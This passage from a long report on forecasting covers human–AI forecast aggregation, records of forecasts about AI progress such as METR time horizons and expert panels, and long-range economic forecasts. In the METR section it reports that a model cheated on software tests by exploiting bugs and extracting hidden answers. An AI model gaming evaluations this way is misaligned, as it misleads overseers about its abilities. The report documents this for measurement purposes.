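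Tiwari and colleagues found a similar effect in the other direction. When the language model was given the existing forecast before making its own, combining the two helped about half as much.

Using a different company's model for the research may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison probably exaggerates the models' shared mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who both gave exactly the right probabilities would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be the same on every question. But the models did share a real bias toward "yes", overestimating its chance by 7 to 14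 percentage points on average.

Spiro found no sign that such errors had spread to Metaculus's human forecasters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and the post-release forecasts started in February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for about two months.

The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues offers tentative evidence of how errors might spread. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, people with the bad assistant were individually more accurate than people with DaVinci-003, but their median forecast was less accurate, with an average error of 0.28 on the study's scale compared with 0.15. The figure for the good assistant's group was 0.11. One would expect the bad assistant's results if it corrected wild guesses but pulled everyone in the same wrong direction. With the Bitcoin question included, the bad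 assistant's group had the most accurate median forecast, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

The ministry can protect itself fairly easily by having the official write down a probability before she sees any AI-produced research or forecast. It can also give each person different material to read. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which giving forecasters different evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence.

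### Human review and its future

There is less evidence about people reviewing AI forecasts than about averaging. The closest example is a stock control experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which participants saw a language model's recommended order before deciding how much to buy. They improved on the recommendations by using their knowledge of the context. For example, the model sometimes had not accounted for the loss of an earlier order, so people ordered more. A reviewer in the ministry might similarly notice that an AI forecaster had counted a planned hospital upgrade as finished.

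Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Its article *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the benchmark does not measure the ability to formulate the right questions. Warren Hatch, the company's chief executive, says in the article that he expects people to remain useful where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because "machines are backward looking by definition". This is not a strong argument, since people also learn from the past. The point about formulating questions is stronger, because a good question depends on what the decision-maker needs to know.

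De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. In his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), he argues that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He concedes that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability or miss connections, but people do these things too.

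Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess. For about ten years, until around 2004, a human partner could improve a chess computer's play. After that, computers were much stronger than people. But both players in chess see the whole board, whereas in forecasting an official may know things that no AI system can look up.

Human forecasts would add less to a combined forecast as AI systems became more accurate, and simple arithmetic gives some idea of how quickly. If people and AI systems are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their forecasts halves the mean squared error of the AI forecast alone. If people's typical errors are twice as large as the AI system's, the best weighting of the two forecasts reduces it by 20%, and if they are four times as large, by 6%. The benefit shrinks faster if the errors are correlated.

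When a question has plenty of public information, a ministry already has little reason to let an official adjust a good AI forecast on a hunch. People can still help by choosing questions that matter to the decision, supplying confidential information and catching gross errors such as a wrong unit or a misread deadline. The ministry should keep both the AI system's original probability and the official's revision so that it can later score them and find out whether the revisions help.

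## The record of forecasts about AI progress

The probability of an AI-run attack on hospitals depends partly on how capable AI systems become while the backups are in service, so the finance ministry's forecasters also have to predict AI progress. Researchers have been scoring these predictions since 2022. Most groups of forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but one large group was about right in 2025, and some forecasts were too high.

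### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI held a tournament on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on these subjects. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. FRI also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The tournament is best known for its estimates of extinction risk, which a later section discusses.

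By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
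| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. The logarithmic penalty for the Olympiad result was 5.4 bits for superforecasters and 3.5 bits for experts.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the participants did not underestimate new technology in general. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate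 on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to optimism as well as knowledge.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. FRI notes that many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The algorithms' success is therefore less surprising, and it is weak evidence of how well they would predict AI.

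### Earlier and later contests

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had already found the same bias on a smaller set of questions. He commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks through the platform Hypermind, and after a year the true scores were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. He had also underestimated progress, so in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with forecasts from Hypermind, Metaculus and FRI's tournament. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his forecasts and Metaculus's were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated progress, and by the widest margin. Some forecasters had evidently learned from the first year, though two benchmarks are too few to rank them reliably.

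A survey by the website AI Digest gives a more favourable picture. It asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. They could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how accurate they were.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
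|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
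| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On the five benchmarks, the intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. Epoch later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3%, which may lower the 81% slightly. The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench and too pessimistic about Cybench. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

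These forecasters were an unusual group, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Participants who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not significant, so the results don't show that people who believe in fast progress forecast it better.

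Some people who expected fast progress overestimated it. In May 2025, the Epoch reviewer expected the year's best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50%, because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, concedes that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. It now estimates that AI reached the speedup it had originally estimated only late in the year.

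### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score can't exceed its maximum, so it stops measuring progress once AI systems get nearly everything right. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks they can complete. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains, the researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is

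P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times in five. Both are measures of human working time, and a model may finish the same task much faster.

The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar that does not measure reliable performance, and that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. The curve allows a rough estimate. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.84 and the 95% horizon is about half an hour.

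Forecasters care most about how quickly the horizon grows. METR originally estimated that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold each year, and that growth might have accelerated since 2024. The early evidence for an acceleration was weak because it came from only six models. A later analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, uses METR's updated estimates to find a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, but notes that METR's choice of tasks could have caused the change. Other recent estimates are around four months.

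The disagreement is hard to settle because the test has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Only five of the test's 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026).

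Cheating has made the measurements even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

The suite also covers only part of what people do at work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that a program scores every task, which excludes many tasks that require judgment. It also criticises the small, unrepresentative sample of people who provided the human times. METR acknowledges much of this. In November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on a revised set of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time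 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

Every month, FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Asking the same people repeatedly lets FRI see how their views change and, eventually, whose were most accurate. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports on one early survey, answered by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Many of the questions are about the end of 2026, 2030 or 2040, so the panel's record is still short.

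In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, FRI asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every d months for the remaining 8.4 months, it would reach 1.5 × 2^(8.4/d) hours by the end of the year.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours |
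| 3.5 months | 7.9 hours |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Both are almost exactly what the original seven-month trend implies, and about half of what the faster trend implies. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, the last firm 80% figure from the old suite. That result nearly reached the year-end forecasts with more than seven months left. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model at 4 hours, which would already exceed both medians.

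The experts expected even slower progress over the longer range. Their median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours was 2030, whereas even the seven-month trend would reach it in September 2027. Their two medians imply little more than one doubling in the four years after 2026. The superforecasters' median was 2028, so this time they expected faster progress than the experts.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% before the institute published the results. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on the article noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that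 earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. A score based on 15 problems is noisy, but the 2026 forecast was still too low.

LEAP participants also predicted when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, which Good Judgment notes was the most bullish forecast of any group. That date now looks cautious because FRI announced parity only five months later, although AI systems have yet to pull ahead.

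### Why the forecasts were too low

One possible reason is that forecasters relied on base rates in a field where the past is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten suggests that reasoning from a big idea, which usually fails, may work for forecasting AI. The idea here would be scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

The LEAP forecasts suggest a narrower problem. The forecasters' medians matched a trend that started in 2019, but the four-month trend was also a base rate, and a more recent one. On Cybench, some of those who explained their forecasts did not extend any trend and said only that the benchmark looked hard. Extending an up-to-date trend might have corrected both mistakes. It would not have protected anyone against a sudden slowdown, and the forecasters who raised their FrontierMath predictions after o3 ended up about 10% too high.

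The record may also contain fewer separate mistakes than it seems to, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four events forecast in the 2022 tournament. If the events had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they had been so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the others, the chance would have been 2.3% by the superforecasters' estimates and 8.6% by the experts', and an event with an 8.6% chance is hardly proof of bias. These calculations treat each probability as the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred.

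MATH and MMLU also appeared in both Steinhardt's contest and FRI's tournament, so the two sets of results partly reflect the same surprise. That surprise doesn't explain why experts made forecasts in late 2025 that again underestimated progress, when the earlier results were public. By period, forecasters clearly underestimated progress from 2021 to 2025, were roughly right about benchmarks in the 2025 survey, and probably underestimated progress for 2026. This is reasonable evidence of a bias, but much weaker than the number of missed questions suggests.

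People who work closely with the measurements have made similar errors. In early 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she had made a month before already seemed much too conservative. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, METR's range is 1.3 to 3, so its lower end agrees with the top of his. The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning about AI's share of the speed-up, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

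### Whether benchmarks overstate capability

Critics also argue that AI has improved less than its test scores suggest. Naam uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, performance on real tasks would trail the extrapolation by five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubles every four months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

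A few months of data can't establish a trend, and employees may give harder tasks to better models, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. But other evidence also points to a gap. OpenAI says its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models are improving at this too, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Opus 5.5.

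None of this explains why people underestimated benchmark scores, because they were asked to forecast the scores themselves. But it does affect what we can infer from the scores. A model that solves 82% of Cybench's competition problems will not necessarily succeed in 82% of attacks on hospitals. On the other hand, customers seem to have found AI more useful than forecasters expected. Even the AI Digest participants, who were unusually confident in fast progress, predicted only about half of the revenue that the three companies reached.

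### Whether AI forecasters share the bias

Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. It cites a forecast from early summer 2026 that gave a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. OpenAI has since claimed a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, but the forecast would count as a miss only if mathematicians confirmed a full solution. Even then, one miss would be weak evidence, and competent AI forecasters are so new that few of their predictions about AI have resolved.

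There are good reasons to expect AI forecasters to share the bias, though. They read the same articles and expert surveys as human forecasters. In its standard prompt, Metaculus also tells its bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which is sensible advice on most questions but would lower forecasts of AI progress.

FRI researchers told Astral Codex Ten that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not work, because the system raises its estimates on every AI-related question without working out what fast progress would imply. In 2025, raising every estimate would have improved the forecasts of Cybench scores and AI revenue, but it would have worsened the forecast of public concern about technology, which was already three times too high.

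## Forecasting social and economic change over years and decades

The number of people out of work in 2035 will depend on AI capabilities, but also on how quickly firms adopt the technology, which laws constrain them and what new jobs appear. A government therefore could not predict it from a forecast of AI capabilities alone, even a perfect one. Forecasts of such changes take years to resolve, but researchers have now scored several sets of older forecasts.

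### Social scientists against simple models

In May 2020 the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, began a tournament on societal change in the United States. Teams received past data on life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, political polarisation, ideological preferences, and racial and gender bias. They forecast these measures for each of the next 12 months. In the first round, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts in a second round, with newer data.

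The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those from simple statistical methods that use no knowledge of society. Suppose average life satisfaction was 6.0, 6.2 and 6.4 in the last three months. The historical average gives a forecast of 6.2 for next month, assuming no change gives 6.4, and extending a straight line through the data gives 6.6. Grossmann and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that the social scientists were on average no more accurate than these methods or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

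By May 2020 the scientists knew that a pandemic was under way. The simple methods did not use this information, yet on average it gave the scientists no advantage. The first year of the pandemic was arguably a bad time to test any forecaster, however. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the team had expertise in the subject, included people from several disciplines, used a simple model and relied on past data. The teams chose their own methods, so the methods may not explain the difference in accuracy.

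In FRI's 2022 tournament, too, an algorithm that extended the current trend beat individual participants. A government forecasting a social statistic one year ahead should probably start with the recent trend and depart from it only for a specific reason. Advanced AI might be such a reason, but these tournaments can't show whether experts would recognise this in time.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

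Tetlock and several colleagues scored much longer-range forecasts, which experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Astral Codex Ten calls the study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-range forecasting. The questions were about things that rarely change, mainly which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change.

Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation more accurately than generalists did, but not border changes. On subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage, accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened. A plausible explanation is that a nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs large facilities that specialists can watch. Borders often move after a sudden political collapse, and within five years of the 1988 forecasts the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had all broken up.

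Small annual risks add up over decades. If a country has a 1% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons each year, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. A forecaster who judges the annual risk correctly but thinks only about the next few years might give 5% for the whole period, which is too low by a factor of about four.

Everyone also looks accurate on questions about rare changes. If 3 of 30 countries acquire weapons, a forecaster who gives every country 10% has a Brier score of 0.09 without being able to tell the countries apart. The comparison between specialists and generalists is more informative because both groups answered the same questions, but it rests on few events. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had obtained a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then.

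Some evidence suggests that experts can foresee slow, visible processes decades ahead. Training millions of workers or building power stations for data centres may be such processes. A sudden collapse in demand for office workers would probably be harder to foresee, as the end of the Soviet Union was.

### A million forecasts from markets and platforms

A much larger study covers shorter periods. In October 2026 Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, and his colleagues published an analysis in *PNAS* of resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that it covered 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years and twelve subjects, with horizons from a few hours to several years. According to the summary in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events forecast at p% happened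 about p% of the time.

The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. According to NEWSru.co.il, they became more accurate after that mostly because traders got better at distinguishing the events that would happen from those that would not. Early calibration alone doesn't show that traders could make this distinction, because forecasts that repeat the base rate are also calibrated. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume. That claim is too strong if the early forecasts contained little more than base rates.

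Errors on the subjects that matter most to governments are also hard to see in the overall figure. The platforms overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. In Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, Gilead says about 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. If 5% of the questions had been about security, and the platforms had been 12 percentage points too high on all of them, the average error across the whole set would have risen by only 0.6 points.

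Gilead says that security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time, so an error of 12 points is realistic. He also found that people forecast war more accurately than peace, and he suspects that their wish for peace affects their judgment even when they have money at stake.

The finance ministry could not simply apply this correction to the risk of an AI-run attack, because a result at 75% is very weak evidence about forecasts near the ministry's 2% threshold. The recalibration formula described earlier allows at least two adjustments that turn 75% into 63%. One lowers the log-odds of every forecast by the same amount, which would turn 4% into 2.3%. The other pulls every forecast toward 50%, which would turn 4% into 18%. The first is more plausible because the platforms generally overestimated security events.

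The bias on technology need not contradict the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress, because errors can run in opposite directions within the same broad subject. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. A government that lowered all its technology forecasts because of Gilead's finding could make its AI forecasts worse.

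### What economists expect from AI

None of these studies covers an economy that AI is changing quickly. For such an economy, governments have only forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050.

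Respondents first gave all-things-considered forecasts. They then estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for AI capabilities by 2030, and made new forecasts for each scenario, assuming it had come true.

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
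- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenarios specified what AI could do but not how widely firms used it, so respondents had to judge how much regulation or habit would delay adoption.

Economists gave an average probability of 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress, but their overall forecasts stayed close to historical trends. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population, possible infrastructure shortages and the economic effects of earlier general-purpose technologies. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%, somewhat above official and private projections. The table compares the effects of these growth rates if each continued for 20 years.

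| Forecast | Annual growth | Size of the economy after 20 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical long-run projection | 1.7% | 1.40 |
| Typical medium-run projection | 2.0% | 1.49 |
| Median respondent in every group | 2.5% | 1.64 |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 1.99 |
| Experts generally, if AI progress is rapid | about 4% | 2.19 |

If AI progress is rapid, experts expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth by then. These changes would be large, but each has a precedent in US history. Economic growth was about as high as forecast after the Second World War, and labor force participation was as low before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

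This forecast is surprisingly mild for a world in which machines outperform people at most tasks. It is also uncertain, since the economists' forecasts vary much more under the rapid scenario than in their overall views. Estimates from economic models also differ, even for much weaker AI. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 points. The main difference is how many tasks the three economists expect firms to automate at a profit.

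### Disagreement about progress and about effects

Two economists can disagree about growth because they expect different AI systems or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. Karger and colleagues can use the scenarios to separate these causes, because an overall forecast should equal the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by each scenario's probability. Here is a simplified example with two scenarios and invented numbers.

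| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 15% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Ben | 50% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Clara | 15% | 8% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

Anna and Ben disagree only about AI progress, while Anna and Clara disagree only about its effects. An analysis of the variance in the real forecasts found that most disagreement about the long run came from different views of the effects of AI progress. Forecasters also differed more within each group than between groups, so whether a government consults economists or people who work at AI companies matters less than one might expect.

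Given this finding, more accurate forecasts of AI progress could help only to a limited extent. Anna may be underestimating how fast AI will improve, which is the mistake described in the previous section. But even if she adopted Ben's 50%, her growth forecast would rise by only 0.4 points. To settle her disagreement with Clara, she would need evidence about what highly capable AI does to an economy, and no economy has yet had such AI.

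However, experts may not have fully considered what the rapid scenario involves when they answered. A respondent who has spent years studying ordinary growth could accept the scenario as a premise and still forecast growth only slightly different from familiar rates. In some economic models, growth accelerates without an obvious limit if AI automates both production and research. Economists may have good reasons to reject that conclusion, such as the time it takes to build factories, but a survey of their forecasts can't show whether those reasons are right.

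### What can be checked soon

The forecasts for 2030 will start to resolve early in 2031, when statistical agencies publish the year's figures. Those for 2050 will resolve too late to help anyone prepare for the changes they describe. Many of the questions FRI asks its LEAP panel concern the end of 2026, so they will give earlier evidence of how well similar experts forecast, though mostly on AI capabilities.

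Even the 2030 results will provide little evidence about which growth forecasts are right. If growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points around its average from year to year, it would take about 35 years of data to distinguish average growth of 2.5% from 2.0% with 95% confidence, and about nine years to distinguish 3.5% from 2.5%. More extreme forecasts are easier to test. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. If unemployment is still 5% in 2030, that will be evidence against his forecast, though he stated only a possibility.

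Forecasts that depend on a scenario are harder to score. At most one scenario can come true, so at least two-thirds of those forecasts will never resolve. It may also be unclear which scenario came true. For example, by 2030 AI might outperform every freelance programmer while robots still struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen. Respondents chose the scenario that fitted best on balance, and two judges could reasonably choose differently.

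No statistic will measure how many jobs AI has eliminated. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. Karger and colleagues review both studies. If economists can't agree on what caused a decline that has already happened, they will struggle to determine whether AI caused half of a much slower decline by 2050.

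### Political scientists and AI systems

AI forecasters have so far played little part in this work. One recent exception is *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. The group collected forecasts from the AI forecasters Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch and presented them alongside those of the Metaculus community. It also asked its panel of political scientists to forecast six of the same events. It published the AI systems' reasoning as well as their probabilities.

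The participants did not forecast at the same time, which makes the comparison less fair.

| Forecaster | Date of forecasts |
|---|---|
| Mantic | 16 June |
| Preseen | 8 July (yes-or-no questions) and 21 July (three-stage questions) |
| FutureSearch | 7–27 July |
| Political scientists | up to 27 July |
| Metaculus community | 11 August |

The Metaculus forecasts could reflect eight more weeks of news than Mantic's. If a court ruling in late July made an event look much more likely, the Metaculus forecasters would score better on it without having better judgment. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing each AI system's forecast with the Metaculus forecast from the day the system answered.

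Bright Line Watch also publishes a version of the experts' forecasts that corrects for pessimism. This is sensible if the experts have been too pessimistic in the past, but the raw and corrected forecasts need separate scores because the corrected version adds a statistical adjustment to the experts' judgment.

The group keeps resolved and annulled questions on display so that failures stay visible, and it last checked their status on 19 August. Six events are too few to rank political scientists against AI systems, whatever the outcomes. An AI system with a 60% chance of being closer to the truth than the experts on each event would beat them on at least four of the six only 54% of the time, even if the events were independent. Political events in one country are rarely independent, since a single election or court decision can affect several.

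### Testing AI on the past

AI skill at forecasting over decades is nearly untested because competent AI forecasters are so new, and by the time a 25-year forecast resolves, the system that made it will be long obsolete. Developers can't test a current model by asking it what will happen after 1997, because its training data covers those years. Using stored web pages in backtests doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

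Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then asking it to forecast them. The most reliable way to do this is to train a new model only on books, newspapers and journals published before a cutoff, such as 1930. Researchers would then ask the model for probabilities of events in the 5, 10 and 25 years after the cutoff and score the answers immediately. By repeating this with several cutoffs, they could measure how fast accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, as Tetlock and colleagues did for people.

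Some suitable models exist. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a family of small models called Ranke-4B, each on texts up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. They built the models mainly to study how people wrote and thought at the time, rather than to score forecasts. Financial economists have built another series, ChronoGPT, with yearly cutoffs from 1999, to test predictions of share returns without hindsight. Researchers could already test a model with a 1999 cutoff on questions about the following 25 years.

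Later knowledge can still get into the training data. Digital archives contain wrong dates. For example, a library may date a book to 1925 although the scanned copy has a preface from 1960. A few stray sentences about a "First World War" would be enough for a model trained on text up to 1930 to infer that a second one followed. Developers also have to teach a model to answer questions in conversation. If they use examples written by a modern AI system, those examples may carry modern assumptions, even if they never mention a later event.

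Researchers also know what happened, which can bias their choice of questions. Someone writing questions today for a model with a 1930 knowledge cutoff will naturally ask about nuclear weapons, computers and the Soviet Union, but probably not about the many inventions and crises that people at the time expected and that never came. A model that always answered "yes" might therefore do well.

Using questions that people wrote at the time would avoid this, but many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't define "reliable". A 1983 forecast was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number" of farms by 2000. A researcher who set precise thresholds for these forecasts today would already know the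 outcomes.

The questions that Tetlock's experts answered would be a better choice, because they were precise enough to score and come with human forecasts for comparison. The model's training texts would have to end close to the date of those forecasts. Texts running to 1999, for example, would include reports of India's and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, which had not yet happened when the experts made their forecasts in 1997.

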